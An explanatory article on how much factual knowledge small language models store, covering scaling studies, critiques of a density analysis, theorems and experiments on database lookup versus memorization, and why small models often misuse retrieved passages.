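At the bottom of the S-shaped curve, models fill in a template. Llama 3.2 1B produced 215 references, of which only 22 were verifiable, and eight of its nine political science references were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. In the middle, accuracy rises steadily with size. SourceVerify fully confirmed 30% of the references from Llama 3.1 8B, 63% from the 70B version and 72% from the 405B version. At the top, gains on well-covered topics level off, though the largest open model tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro, still scored above the leading closed models.

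Larger models also recall more obscure papers. The real papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled had a median of 2,419 citations, against 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on rural school dropout prevention, though the rounded coefficients they publish give about 33 trillion. Both figures are long extrapolations from a curve they fitted on models of up to 405 billion parameters.

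Matthew Smith, one of the study's five authors, co-founded SourceVerify, but the other four ran its validation. In 301 human ratings, the service never marked a fabricated reference as real. The study did not estimate a trend over time, but one comparison suggests that a newer release does not necessarily know more. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.45, while the older Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.61.

### Do skills compress while facts do not?

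Bojie Li explains the split between reasoning and recall by dividing a model's parameters among language, skills and facts. He argues that better training can reduce the number of parameters needed for language and skills, but not the number needed for facts. His argument depends on several claims, some better supported than others.

A skill is one procedure that works on many inputs, so a better training method may fit it into fewer weights. The gains on GPQA and MMLU-Pro support this, although some may come from benchmark questions leaking into training data.

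A rare fact needs its own bits, as the counting argument proves for facts with no pattern. Li's data also show that reasoning can't make up for missing facts. In 30 pairs of models with and without a reasoning mode, reasoning added 2.3 points on average, with the largest gains in tiers 3 and 4 and none in tier 7.

Combined with a fixed number of bits per parameter, these claims imply a limit on how many facts a model can store. They imply a flat trend only if models are already near that limit, and the evidence suggests they are not. Llama 3 8B scored 43.8% on Li's questions, which is typical of a 17-billion-parameter model, while Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B v2 scored 34.0%, which is typical of a 4-billion-parameter one. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 74.8% with 284 billion parameters, and DeepSeek V3 scored 68.8% with 671 billion. Some of these differences reflect how readily a model guesses, but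 probably not all. Training choices seem to change how much a model of a given size knows severalfold, so there is room for improvement.

The flat trend therefore seems to reflect what developers did between 2023 and 2026 more than a fixed limit. They had strong reasons to improve reasoning and coding, and little reason to train small models on obscure facts such as the founding dates of minor towns. Li's own division of the parameters implies some progress, since skills that use fewer parameters should leave more for facts.

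Li overstates his result by calling it a falsification of the Densing Law. Sturb and LawrenceC note that the law was never meant to cover factual recall. The law also tracks the best model at each date, whereas Li's fit tracks the average, which could stay flat while the best models improve.

### Guesses, refusals and the choice of questions

Sorting questions by which landmark model could answer them creates part of the link between size and score. A tier 4 question is by definition one that a larger Qwen model could answer and a smaller one could not, so the R² of 0.91 is probably too high. The link also appears without this sorting. Smith and colleagues used no such filter and still found that size accounted for 79% of the variation in the average scores of their 16 models.

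It is less clear how the sorting would flatten a time trend. Sturb and LawrenceC re-estimated the trend without the landmark models, without the reasoning variants, and with a separate baseline for each developer and each model family. The trend always stayed within 0.4 points a month of zero. These checks still used the questions selected using the landmark models, so the flat SimpleQA result matters despite its small sample.

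Refusals can affect a model's score more than a tenfold difference in size. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1% and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet 72.6%, a larger gap than the fitted line predicts for models that differ tenfold in size. Sonnet 4 declined to answer 85% of the tier 5 questions, and the older model declined 15%. If newer open models also refuse more often, their scores could hide real gains in knowledge. But the first version of the study subtracted a point for each wrong answer, which rewards refusing over guessing, and its trend was also flat, at −0.10 points a month. For refusals to hide a gain, it would have to be missed under both scoring rules, even though they treat refusals in opposite ways.

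Guessing inflates the scores of some very small models. Gemma 3 270M, with 268 million parameters, scored 17% on tier 5 and 12% on tier 7, where Llama 3.1 8B scored 3% and 1%. Gemma almost certainly doesn't store more facts than Llama. The test doesn't penalize wrong answers, and it gives half a mark for correctly naming a researcher's field without any supporting detail.

The study also warrants caution because, as Li acknowledged, his software agents produced the paper, code and data in about four days, with no outside review. Sturb and LawrenceC judged 131 of the 1,400 questions ambiguous or wrong. They also found that the code rounded negative tier scores up to zero, although the paper said it did not. Correcting both problems cut the estimated size of GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Li's revision uses simpler scoring, but its 90% prediction interval still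 spans a factor of about 3.2 in either direction, so a model estimated at 10 billion parameters could plausibly have 3 to 32 billion.

That error is too large for the study to show how big a closed model is or whether a particular training method doubled the number of facts a model stores. An average over 100 models is much more reliable, because individual errors partly cancel. The claim that recall has not kept pace with reasoning depends only on the average, and it held up in a re-analysis by critics.

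These tests also count only facts a model can produce unprompted. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight models of roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters on 150 invented facts. The models learned to recognise a correct answer before they could produce it. A likely reason is that telling a true founding year from a false one takes about one bit of information, while picking it out of 500 plausible years takes about nine. A small model may therefore hold partial information about facts it fails to recall, which helps users check an answer they already have but not get one from the model.

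### What a distilled student inherits

An 8-billion-parameter student model can easily learn common facts from its teacher, since it has room for nearly everything in tiers 1 and 2 and ordinary training already teaches it most of that. It can't store all the rare facts that a 671-billion-parameter teacher holds, because the teacher has 84 times its capacity at the same number of bits per parameter. The student could still learn a chosen subset, such as one company's product catalogue, if its training repeated those facts often enough.

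Li's results give a rough test of whether training a small model on a larger model's outputs transfers facts. DeepSeek R1, with 671 billion parameters, scored 70.3% overall and 68% on tier 5. DeepSeek also trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on R1's outputs, and it scored 57.2% and 36%. Llama 3.3 70B, without that training, scored 56.8% and 30%, so the training closed little of the gap to R1. DeepSeek was trying to transfer reasoning, so this shows only that rare facts don't transfer automatically with it. Similarly, Xiao and colleagues found that distilled models usually had lower density on general benchmarks than the models they came from.

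Distillation can also make a student model lose facts it already stored. When Davidson and colleagues continued training their models on unrelated material, the models' ability to produce the earlier facts fell sharply, while their ability to recognise them declined more slowly. A student trained mainly on worked mathematics may likewise lose some factual recall.

Alkiek and colleagues tested five recent models of about 2 to 4 billion parameters on MedQA, a set of medical board questions. The models averaged 64.3%, compared with 94.7% for GPT-5. Their average rose to 74.9% when they could look up instructions that GPT-5 had written in advance. Each instruction contained background knowledge, a procedure and a list of common mistakes. The procedures and lists of mistakes helped only on questions where a model's answers varied. Only the background knowledge helped on questions that a model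 got wrong on every attempt.

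## What a small model gains from looking facts up

A model with no stored information about a fact can only guess it. Lin and Xu note that the chance of a correct guess shrinks exponentially with the number of unknown bits, while a model that can query a store of facts needs only one call. In the synthetic data of Houliston and colleagues, a random guess at a person's whole record succeeds about once in 2.5 billion tries, but four lookups retrieve it.

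A model could avoid guessing by storing the facts in its weights, but the counting argument shows that the weights must then grow with the table. Proving a separation also requires showing that a model with a database does not have to grow. Houliston and colleagues prove this in the same paper, which ICLR 2026 lists as *Tool use is provably more scalable than in-weight memory*.

### One network for every database

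Let |A| be the number of attributes, meaning the kinds of thing a user can ask about a person. Houliston and colleagues prove that some transformer with at most 8 layers and O(|A|²) parameters answers every question correctly from whichever table it can query. This bound on parameters grows with the square of the number of attributes and doesn't depend on the number of people or possible values.

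The proof builds the network by hand. Every question follows a template with an opening phrase, a name and a closing phrase, as in "Where was Thierry de Sienne born?" The network has to turn this question into the query "FIND birthplace FOR Thierry de Sienne". For simplicity, suppose each word is one token, the question mark is another, and the query contains no other tokens.

The network first recognises the attribute. Layer 1 works out the position of each token. Layer 2 compares each token with the opening phrase of every attribute. A token that matches the word in its place scores 1 divided by the length of the phrase, and any other token scores −2. Layer 3 keeps a running total of the scores. For the phrase "Where was", the first two tokens score a half each, so the total reaches exactly 1 at "was" and the network sets a flag for birthplace. The phrase "When was", which belongs to the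 birth date, scores −2 on the first word, so its total stays below 1.

After the question mark, the network writes the fixed part of the query, "FIND birthplace FOR". The flag determines the phrase, and the distance from the question mark determines the next word in it.

To copy the name into the query, the model has to work out which tokens the name occupies. The opening phrase ends at token 2 and the question mark is token 7, five tokens later. The closing phrase "born?" takes up two of those five, so the name is tokens 3 to 5. The fixed part of the query takes up tokens 8 to 10, so tokens 11 to 13 must be copies of tokens 3 to 5, each from eight places back. Layers 4 to 7 compute these distances and do the copying, and layer 8 closes the query.

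The database then returns "Germany", and the network copies that word into "Thierry de Sienne was born in Germany". Houliston and colleagues prove the query half in detail and argue that the answer half works the same way.

For each attribute, the weights store an opening phrase, a closing phrase and the name of a database field. They store no people's names or attribute values, so the network handles a person who never appeared in training as easily as one who did. The theorem shows that such weights exist, but not whether training finds them. It gives the rate at which the number of parameters grows, but no specific number.

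### Where the assumptions fail

The proof requires each attribute to have its own opening phrase. "Where was Thierry de Sienne born?" and "Where was Thierry de Sienne educated?" start with the same two words, so the network as constructed could not choose between them. Houliston and colleagues say that a longer proof could relax this requirement, as well as the rule that a question contains only one question mark, which "Where was ?uestlove born?" breaks.

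One other restriction must remain in some form, because two different requests must never produce the same question. If one template starts with "Who is" and another with "Who is the wife of", then "Who is the wife of Bath?" could be about Chaucer's character or the wife of a Mr Bath.

Questions outside the templates are a larger problem in practice. "What is Thierry de Sienne's country of birth?" matches no opening phrase, so the network never sets a flag. A language model trained on ordinary text can often turn such a question into the right query, but the theorem does not cover that ability. In a 2026 talk, Ambroise Odonnat, one of Houliston's co-authors, extended the templates to yes-or-no questions such as "Is Paris the capital of France?" The network cannot answer these by copying alone, because it also has to compare the returned value with the one in the question.

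The theorem also assumes that names are unique and spelled correctly. The table holds one value for each combination of name and attribute, so it cannot store separate values for two people called Mary Smith. If a user misspells a name, the network copies the misspelling into the query and the lookup fails.

Finally, the database has to be correct, because the network passes on whatever value it receives. The network must also copy that value exactly. An illustration in the paper accidentally shows a copying error, in which the database returns a birth date in 1998 but the answer gives the year as 1988.

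### When the question does not contain the key

In this construction, the user's question supplies the search key, which is the person's name. *Knowledge-Augmented Reasoning Distillation for Small Language Models in Knowledge-Intensive Tasks* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2023) analyses a case where the model may have to supply the key itself. The analysis starts from a theorem Brown and colleagues proved in 2021.

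The setting has N reference strings of d random bits each, which stand for documents. Each training example uses a randomly chosen string and position. It contains the string's number, the bits up to that position, and the next bit as the answer. The model trains on n such examples and must then answer new ones of the same form.

Brown and colleagues set n equal to N and proved that any training procedure whose error rate comes within a vanishing margin of the best possible must retain on the order of n × d bits of information about its training data. About 37% of the strings then appear exactly once among the examples. The model can learn such a string only from that one example, and random bits do not compress.

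Kang and colleagues add a knowledge base that contains the N strings and R irrelevant ones, in no particular order and without their numbers. They prove that a model can then come within ε of the same best error rate while retaining only on the order of n × log2(N + R) bits.

Their proof uses pointers. For each string number that appears in training, the model stores the first m bits of that string. When a question about the string arrives, the model searches the knowledge base for an entry that starts with those m bits and reads the next bit from it. This can go wrong only if two entries start with the same m bits. Two random strings do so with probability 1/2^m, and there are about (N + R)²/2 pairs of entries, so the chance of any clash is at most

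(N + R)² / (2 × 2^m).

Setting this equal to ε and solving for m gives m = log2((N + R)² / 2ε).

Suppose there are a million documents of 8,000 bits each (about 1,000 characters), a million training examples, 9 million irrelevant documents and a margin of 1%. Without the knowledge base, the model has to retain on the order of 8 billion bits, or about 4 billion parameters at 2 bits each. With it, the model needs a million pointers of log2(10^14 / 0.02) ≈ 52 bits each, which total 52 million bits, or about 26 million parameters. The theorems give growth rates without constants, so the ratio of about 150 between the two sizes is only a rough guide. Making the knowledge base ten times larger adds fewer than 7 bits to each pointer.

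The saving depends on long documents. If each document contained only a birth date, which takes 14 bits, a 52-bit pointer would take more bits than the date.

The theorem shows that pointers are enough, not that every question requires one. In this problem, nearly all questions about long strings quote the string's first 60 bits, which serve as a search key. The model needs its own pointer when a question gives little beyond the string's number. Picking one entry out of 10 million takes at least 23 bits, which must come from either the question or the weights. Houliston's network can stay small because all of them come from the question.

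Many real questions fall between these two cases. Kang and colleagues describe a medical question that lists a patient's symptoms and whose answer depends on a mutation in SOD1, a gene linked to the disease ALS. Searching with the question's words returned an irrelevant passage, while searching with a large model's explanation of the answer found a relevant one. A small model therefore has to know enough medicine to connect the symptoms with ALS before searching a library can help. To reduce the need for this knowledge, Kang and colleagues trained a separate network to reorder the search results. A later section gives their results.

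### Learning to query instead of memorizing

Houliston and colleagues also tested whether training finds a lookup rule like the one in their proof. They took the same two-layer networks that they had trained to memorize, with 2,000 to 600,000 parameters, and trained them to write a query, read the reply and state the answer. They again looked for the smallest network that got 95% of the answers right.

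The size of network needed to answer with a database rose with the number of facts up to about 1,000 facts, or 250 people, much as it did without a database. Beyond that point it stayed nearly constant, while the memorizing networks kept needing about eight more parameters for each additional fact. The memorizing networks also had to be larger to reach higher accuracy, and this increase was steeper for larger tables. Two layers were enough to use the database at this level of accuracy, so the theorem's eight layers are more than this simple task needs.

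Houliston and colleagues explained the change at 1,000 facts with a second test, in which they connected the trained networks to databases of facts that had not appeared in training. Networks trained on small tables did worse than a baseline that gives the same answer to every question, because they had memorized the training answers even though the database reply was in their input. Above 1,000 facts, accuracy on new databases jumped and then stayed stable as the training table grew.

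Houliston and colleagues attribute the switch to the variety of the training examples, which at some point makes the general rule easier to learn than the individual answers. Lack of room was probably not the cause, since a thousand facts contain about 7,800 bits and a network with 600,000 parameters can hold far more. The threshold of 1,000 is specific to their set-up and would presumably differ for other networks and data. But the result suggests that anyone training a small model to query a product catalogue should use many different products, or the model may memorize the examples.

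### Adding facts to a trained model

Houliston and colleagues experimented on six released models that already had general abilities: SmolLM2 models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, and Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion. They trained one copy of each model to memorize between 500 and 50,000 synthetic facts, and another copy to look up the same facts, until recall reached at least 95%. Before and after training, they tested the models on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model picks the most plausible of four endings for a passage.

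The memorizing copies lost HellaSwag accuracy, and they lost more as the number of facts grew. The loss was worst in the smallest models, but even the larger models declined beyond 10,000 facts. The copies that queried the database kept nearly all their accuracy. In the runs with 500 facts, each retained at least 98% of its original score. Their word probabilities on 100 ordinary prompts also stayed close to those of the original models.

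Houliston and colleagues attribute the loss to finite capacity, with new facts overwriting old knowledge. Their figures make it doubtful that this is the main cause. The largest table, of 50,000 facts, contains about 390,000 bits, which is less than 0.2% of the roughly 270 million bits the smallest model could hold at 2 bits per parameter.

The training itself is a more likely cause. The models learned to query in fewer than 20 steps, but memorizing a large table took far longer, and each step changed weights that also served other purposes. Most of the drop in HellaSwag scores came early, before the long final stretch in which recall rose by its last few per cent. The learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, was also 50 times higher for the two smallest SmolLM2 models than for the 8-billion-parameter Llama, which may explain part of the difference between small and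 large models.

The comparison between memorizing and querying is more reliable, because both copies of a model were trained with the same settings. It shows that memorizing by this method does more harm than learning to query, but a gentler method might do less harm. Training to query was also sometimes unstable, and Houliston and colleagues had to stop it early to keep the model from losing other abilities.

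An earlier paper, *Toolformer* (2023), taught language models of five sizes to use a calculator, a question-answering system and a Wikipedia search engine. Models with fewer than about 775 million parameters gained little from any of these tools except Wikipedia search, perhaps because it is the easiest to use. Houliston's 135-million-parameter model had only one query format to learn. How large a model must be to benefit therefore seems to depend on the tool and the training, at least for simple lookups.

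### Keeping facts out of the weights

In all these experiments, the model either starts from nothing or already holds many facts. In *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026) changed the initial training so that fewer facts enter the weights. Zhao and colleagues introduced these models in 2025 as "large memory language models".

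They started with about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia text. GPT-4o marked the facts in a small sample, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the cleaned-up sample marked the rest. Each mark is a database call placed just before the fact. For example, in the sentence "Napoleon was born on August 15, 1769", a call before the date requests Napoleon's birth date and returns it, and then the sentence continues. They also built the database from these calls, and it holds 54.6 million facts.

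Training normally adjusts the weights to make every next token more likely. Zhao and colleagues' important change is to leave out the tokens that the database returns, so training rewards the model for writing the call and for using the returned date, but not for predicting the date itself. When the finished model writes a call, a separate program compares the call's meaning with the database entries and returns the closest one, or "unknown" if nothing is similar enough.

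They trained models with 124 million to 382 million parameters this way, and trained ordinary models of the same design on the same text. The table compares the largest pair with two much bigger released models on three tests. FactScore is the share of claims in generated biographies that a trusted source supports. In T-REx, the model fills in the missing word in a factual statement. The PopQA questions are about entities with fewer than 100 Wikipedia page views a month.

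| Model | FactScore (%) | T-REx (%) | PopQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 382 million parameters, ordinary training | 14.0 | 52.0 | 22.7 |
| 382 million parameters, with database | 31.9 | 58.1 | 50.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 34.0 | 60.5 | 29.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.3 | 67.3 | 29.4 |

The small model with a database comes close to one 18 times its size on the first two tests and is far ahead on rare entities. That fits the closed-book tests, in which small models fall furthest behind on obscure facts. With the database switched off, its FactScore drops to 12.8% and its T-REx score to 38.5%, both below the ordinary model's. Most of the gain therefore comes from the database, though the T-REx score suggests that many facts are still in the weights or easy to guess from context.

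All three tests favour the method because they draw on the kind of facts Wikipedia contains, and the database came from Wikipedia. Zhao and colleagues also forced a lookup at the missing word in T-REx and made calls more likely in the biographies, so these scores are little evidence of whether the model looks things up at the right times. The comparison with the ordinary model of the same size, which had the same text but no database, is sounder.

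The method did not reduce general language ability on five standard benchmarks, where the two 382-million-parameter models averaged 37.8% and 37.7%. But random guessing would score 30.7%, so models this small have little ability to lose.

Moving some facts into a database helps a small model more than moving others. Zhao and colleagues ranked facts by how much looking each one up helped the model predict the text that followed. The name of the biomedical company that Joseph Avellone, a Massachusetts doctor and politician, once ran was near the top. The location of Kagoshima District, which is in Kagoshima Prefecture, was near the bottom. Moving the top half of the facts into the database raised the FactScore of a 176-million-parameter model from 10.1% to 26.1%, and moving the other half added only 4.5 points.

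Zhao and colleagues also compared their database model with ordinary retrieval. For the retrieval test, they gave OpenAI's GPT-2 of the same size (355 million parameters) four Wikipedia passages per question, with no special training. Retrieval did much better on T-REx, 75.8% to 58.7%, probably because the test sentences come word for word from Wikipedia. The database model did better on PopQA, 52.0% to 37.5%, and slightly better on FactScore.

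Moving facts into a database also makes them easier to change. On a test that requires a model to forget some of 200 invented authors, Zhao and colleagues deleted the matching rows without retraining the model. A statistical test then could not distinguish the result from a model that had never seen those authors, and the model's general performance did not fall.

The method took about 3.2 times as much computation as ordinary training. Marking the Wikipedia text took about 5.5 × 10^19 arithmetic operations, though the marked text can be reused for later models. Training then took 6.3 × 10^19, compared with 3.7 × 10^19 for ordinary training, because the calls make the text longer. The finished model is also slower, taking about 21 milliseconds per token against 9.5 for an ordinary one.

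The marking process gave the database 8.5 million different names for relations, such as "Birth Date" or "Debut Opponent". Houliston's theorem is of little use here, because a bound that grows with the square of the number of attributes would allow some 70 trillion parameters even if its constant were 1. Matching by meaning avoids the problem, since a model that can describe what to look up in its own words does not need a flag for every attribute. However, the closest entry may be the wrong one.

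Zhao and colleagues checked 50 lookups from T-REx by hand. In 64%, the call matched the right entry exactly. In 18%, the sentence gave too little context to form a good query. In 10%, the database had no entry, in 6% the entity or relation was ambiguous, and in 2% several entries matched. The models were not trained to handle failed lookups.

In the sample biographies of the footballer Ko Itakura, the ordinary 382-million-parameter model described him as the first album by a Japanese singer. The model with a database correctly gave his position, birthplace and date of birth. But when it queried the database for the manager under whom he became a regular player, the closest entry was "Japan national team", and the model named Shinji Ono instead.

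## When small models fail to use what they retrieve

When a hybrid gives a wrong answer, either the database lacks the fact, the search missed it, or the model misread text that contains it. The remedies differ, so a developer can't tell from a single accuracy figure whether to enlarge the database, improve the search or train the model.

### Coverage, search and reading

Each point of failure has its own measure. Coverage is the share of questions whose answer is somewhere in the store. Search recall is the share of those questions for which the search returns a passage containing the answer. Reading accuracy is the share of questions the model gets right when it has such a passage, which an oracle-retrieval test measures. For a model that knows nothing itself,

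accuracy = coverage × search recall × reading accuracy.

If coverage, search and reading each succeed 80% of the time, accuracy is 51%. Of every 100 questions, 20 fail on coverage, 16 on search and about 13 on reading. Real models also get some answers right from memory, so a test needs a closed-book run for comparison.

*A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) adds a stage between search and reading, because software may drop the right passage when it trims the search results to fit the model's input. Coverage, meaning whether the store contains the answer, gets the least attention. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), which classifies failures described in more than 150 papers, finds that gaps in the store are common in deployed systems but nearly absent from benchmarks, which assume the store contains the answer.

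Reading accuracy depends on how a study decides that a passage contains the answer. The simplest check is whether the answer's words appear in the passage, but a passage can mention Denmark without saying which country Jutland is in. *Sufficient Context* (2024) instead sorts questions by whether the text is enough to answer them. Even when the text was sufficient, the large models in that study gave more wrong answers than refusals.

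### A study in which retrieval mostly failed

Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, tested five models with 360 million to 8 billion parameters under four conditions: no retrieval, keyword search, embedding search (which matches by meaning) and oracle retrieval. Half of the 1,000 questions came from Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, and half from HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from two Wikipedia articles. For each model, Pandey separated the questions it could answer alone from those it could not. The 8-billion-parameter model did not take the oracle test. The others scored as follows:

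| Exact-match accuracy (%) | 360M | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could not answer alone, embedding search | 0.0 | 4.6 | 6.2 | 8.0 |
| Could not answer alone, oracle retrieval | 0.0 | 10.0 | 12.8 | 14.6 |
| Could answer alone, embedding search | 0.0 | 36.0 | 46.4 | 48.8 |
| Could answer alone, oracle retrieval | 0.0 | 43.0 | 54.4 | 58.4 |

Even with oracle retrieval, the models failed on 85% to 100% of the questions they could not answer alone. Retrieval also caused three of the four models to get 42% to 64% of their previously correct answers wrong. The smallest model got all of its previously correct answers wrong, but it had only 11.

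The models could answer fewer than one question in five without retrieval, so the losses were limited to a small group of questions. Overall, embedding search lowered accuracy by 2 to 3 points for the three larger models, and oracle retrieval raised it by 4 to 5.

In most oracle failures, the model wrote something unrelated to the passage. Asked which country the Jutland Peninsula is in, the 3-billion-parameter model described the peninsula as a large body of water. At 7 billion parameters, the model refused to answer in another 24% of failures.

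Pandey's figures allow a rough three-way split of the 7-billion-parameter model's results on 1,000 questions. For 244 questions, no passage in the store contained the answer. For another 593, such a passage existed but embedding search left it out of its top five. Search did return such a passage for the remaining 163. At its overall oracle-retrieval accuracy of about 23%, the model would get about 37 of these right and misread the other 126. Perfect coverage and search would still leave about 770 wrong answers, even though misreading causes the fewest errors in this split, because the model would misread most of the passages it newly received.

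The 593 search failures are suspicious, however. Pandey's store held about 2% of English Wikipedia, sampled by article title, so the article that best answers a question was usually missing. The answer's words still appeared somewhere in the store for 76% of questions, but the best search method placed a passage containing them in its top 20 for only 23%. Many of the "oracle" passages probably contain those words in an unrelated context. A refusal would then be the correct response, and the failure rate of 85% to 100% would partly measure gaps in the store.

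Pandey acknowledges that some passages may mention the answer only incidentally. Removing the lowest-scoring 15% of passages changed the results by at most one point, but that check would not reveal the problem if most of the passages were poor.

### NanoKnow

Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, checked their passages more carefully. They studied nanochat, a family of small models whose entire pre-training text is public. For each question, they searched that text for documents containing the answer, then had an 8-billion-parameter model judge whether each document answered the question. This check rejected about a tenth of the Natural Questions items that had passed the word match. For example, one question asked who Justin Bieber's song "Love Yourself" is about. The listed answer is Rihanna, but the search had found a text about Icelandic musicians who worked with her.

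Gu and colleagues then gave the models about 200 words around the answer. On Natural Questions, accuracy rose from about 1% to 2% for models with 561 million parameters, from 22% to 48% at 1.9 billion and from 28% to 52% at 2.2 billion. The smallest models gained the fewest percentage points. Gu and colleagues conclude that smaller models benefit more, since accuracy was multiplied by 2.4, 2.1 and 1.9 respectively, but these ratios are misleading because the smallest models started at only about 1%.

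Accuracy also depends on the passage. On SQuAD, whose questions people wrote about particular Wikipedia passages, the two larger model sizes scored 54% to 59% with text from the pre-training data and 74% to 78% with the original passages. A model with 2 billion parameters can therefore answer well from a passage that addresses the question directly.

### Why the two studies disagree

Pandey's headline figures separate the questions a model could answer alone from those it could not, while Gu and colleagues' figures combine them. With Pandey's two groups combined, oracle retrieval raised the 7-billion-parameter model from 18.5% to about 23%, a factor of 1.2. That is still far below the doubling in NanoKnow, so the choice of questions explains only part of the disagreement.

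Scoring explains some of the rest. Pandey's exact match requires the whole output to equal the reference answer, apart from details such as capital letters, so "The capital of Australia is Canberra, which was selected as the capital in 1908" counts as wrong. NanoKnow's exact match only requires the reference answer to appear somewhere in the output, and the gains above come from a more flexible test where another language model judges the answers. Accepting long answers would raise Pandey's 14.6% to about 21%. The effect can be much larger. El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models*, cite a test on legal questions in which Mistral 7B scored 7.8% by exact matching and 60.1% by looser matching.

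Pandey's standard prompt told the models to answer from the provided context, which can keep a model from using what it knows. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested a model that was told to answer only from its context and given three true but irrelevant passages per question. The model refused to answer in all 147 runs, although it got about 84% of the questions right with no context and a different instruction. But allowing Pandey's 3-billion-parameter model to use its own knowledge raised its accuracy only from 12.0% to 12.5%, still below the 19.5% it reached without retrieval.

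Seeing the answers in pre-training gave the nanochat models a small advantage. On SQuAD, given the original passage, the 2.2-billion-parameter models scored 75% to 78% when the answer was in their pre-training data and 70% to 74% when it was not.

The quality of the passages is probably the largest factor. Song, Zhuang and Shi (2026), in *LMMR*, tested eight models with 0.8 to 4 billion parameters on HotpotQA, the source of half of Pandey's questions. Like Pandey, they used compressed models and exact-match scoring, but they searched a pool of 30 paragraphs that included the ones needed for the answer. A 2-billion-parameter model got 46% of the questions right and a 4-billion-parameter model got 57%. These models are newer than Pandey's, which may explain part of the improvement.

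In both studies, the smallest models failed almost completely even when the supplied text contained the answer. *Models for minimalist RAG* (2026) attributes near-zero scores among models under 2 billion parameters to strict scoring and failures to follow instructions. Its own 1-billion-parameter model, trained to answer from supplied text, scored 82% by exact match on PopQA, so size alone does not explain the failures. In *Noēsis* (2026), software computes the answer in advance, so the model only has to repeat it instead of finding it in a text. With that change, a 2-billion-parameter model matched larger ones on factual accuracy.

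### A test in fusion physics

A small model that makes good use of retrieved text may still do worse than a large model without retrieval. *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (Radha, Meyerhofer and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 250 expert-written questions about inertial confinement fusion, in which lasers or other drivers compress a capsule of fuel until it ignites. Three language models graded the answers without knowing which model had produced them.

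| Score out of 100 | No retrieval | First research tool | Second research tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 34.7 | 48.5 | 49.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.2 | 63.9 | 64.5 |

Retrieval raised Gemma 4's score by about 14 points, mainly by reducing serious physics errors, and made no statistically significant difference to GPT-5.4's. This closed about half of the gap, leaving Gemma 4 with retrieval 14 points behind GPT-5.4 without it. GPT-5.4 was also one of the three graders, but the final score used the median, so one generous grader could not determine it alone. Radha and colleagues describe their Gemma 4 only as the smaller model, and Gemma 4 comes in several sizes, so the result may not apply to models under 8 billion parameters.

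The test doesn't measure coverage, search and reading separately, so it can't show which one limited Gemma. Missing documents are unlikely to be the only cause, because half of the questions require a numerical calculation or a symbolic derivation. In one example, a ripple between two fluids grows until the simple growth formula stops applying. Retrieval helped GPT-5.6 Sol discuss that limit, but not work out the answer.

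Radha and colleagues also tried putting the knowledge into the weights by training a 49-billion-parameter model on 1.3 million scientific documents and about a million worked questions. Its score rose by 10.7 points to about 40, below what Gemma 4 reached with retrieval and no extra training. The base models differed, so this comparison is only suggestive.

Small hybrids do better against large models when the answers depend on documents the large model has not seen. *Little Brains, Big Feats* (2026) tested models on questions in Russian about a particular document collection. Two 8-billion-parameter models with retrieved text scored 0.72 and 0.60 on one quality measure, while GPT-5-mini without the text scored 0.47. On a second measure, GPT-5-mini (0.86) scored about the same as the better of the two small models (0.87).

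### What embedding search can miss

Keyword search, such as the widely used BM25 method, ranks documents by the words they share with the query. Embedding search turns the query and each document into a list of d numbers, which is a point in d-dimensional space, and returns the k documents whose points best match the query's. Because d is fixed, such a system can return only a limited number of different sets of documents.

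Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, prove this for a store of n documents from which users may want any set of k. They require every wanted document to score at least 2γ higher than every unwanted one, where γ is a safety margin. The number of possible sets then satisfies

C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d,

where C(n, k) counts the ways of choosing k documents out of n.

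In the proof, two queries that must return different sets rank at least one pair of documents in opposite orders, each by a gap of 2γ, so their query points lie at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around the query points therefore never overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ. Volume in d dimensions grows with the dth power of the radius, so at most ((1 + γ)/γ)^d such balls fit.

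For a million documents and a margin of 0.1, the formula requires at least 12 dimensions to be able to return any pair of documents, 52 for any set of 10, and 425 for any set of 100. Embeddings for web-scale search typically have fewer than 1,000 dimensions, and the largest research models have about 4,096. Both therefore have far more dimensions than the formula requires for a question whose answer is in one or two passages.

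Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, make the limit look milder still. They show that the largest margin possible for all sets of k documents is about 1/(2√k), regardless of dimension. For sets of 100 this is 0.05, so Weller's figure of 425 dimensions assumes a margin that no embedding can reach. They also prove that, for n documents, a dimension proportional to k log(n/k) is necessary and sufficient for the best margin. For sets of 10, going from a million documents to a billion multiplies the required dimension by only 1.6.

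Real systems fail much earlier. Weller and colleagues built LIMIT, a set of 50,000 short descriptions of what people like, with queries such as "who likes apples?" Each query has two correct documents, all drawn from the same 46. Leading embedding models struggled to find even 20% of the correct documents within their top 100 results. BM25 was nearly perfect, but its score on a smaller version of the test fell by 89% when the documents used synonyms.

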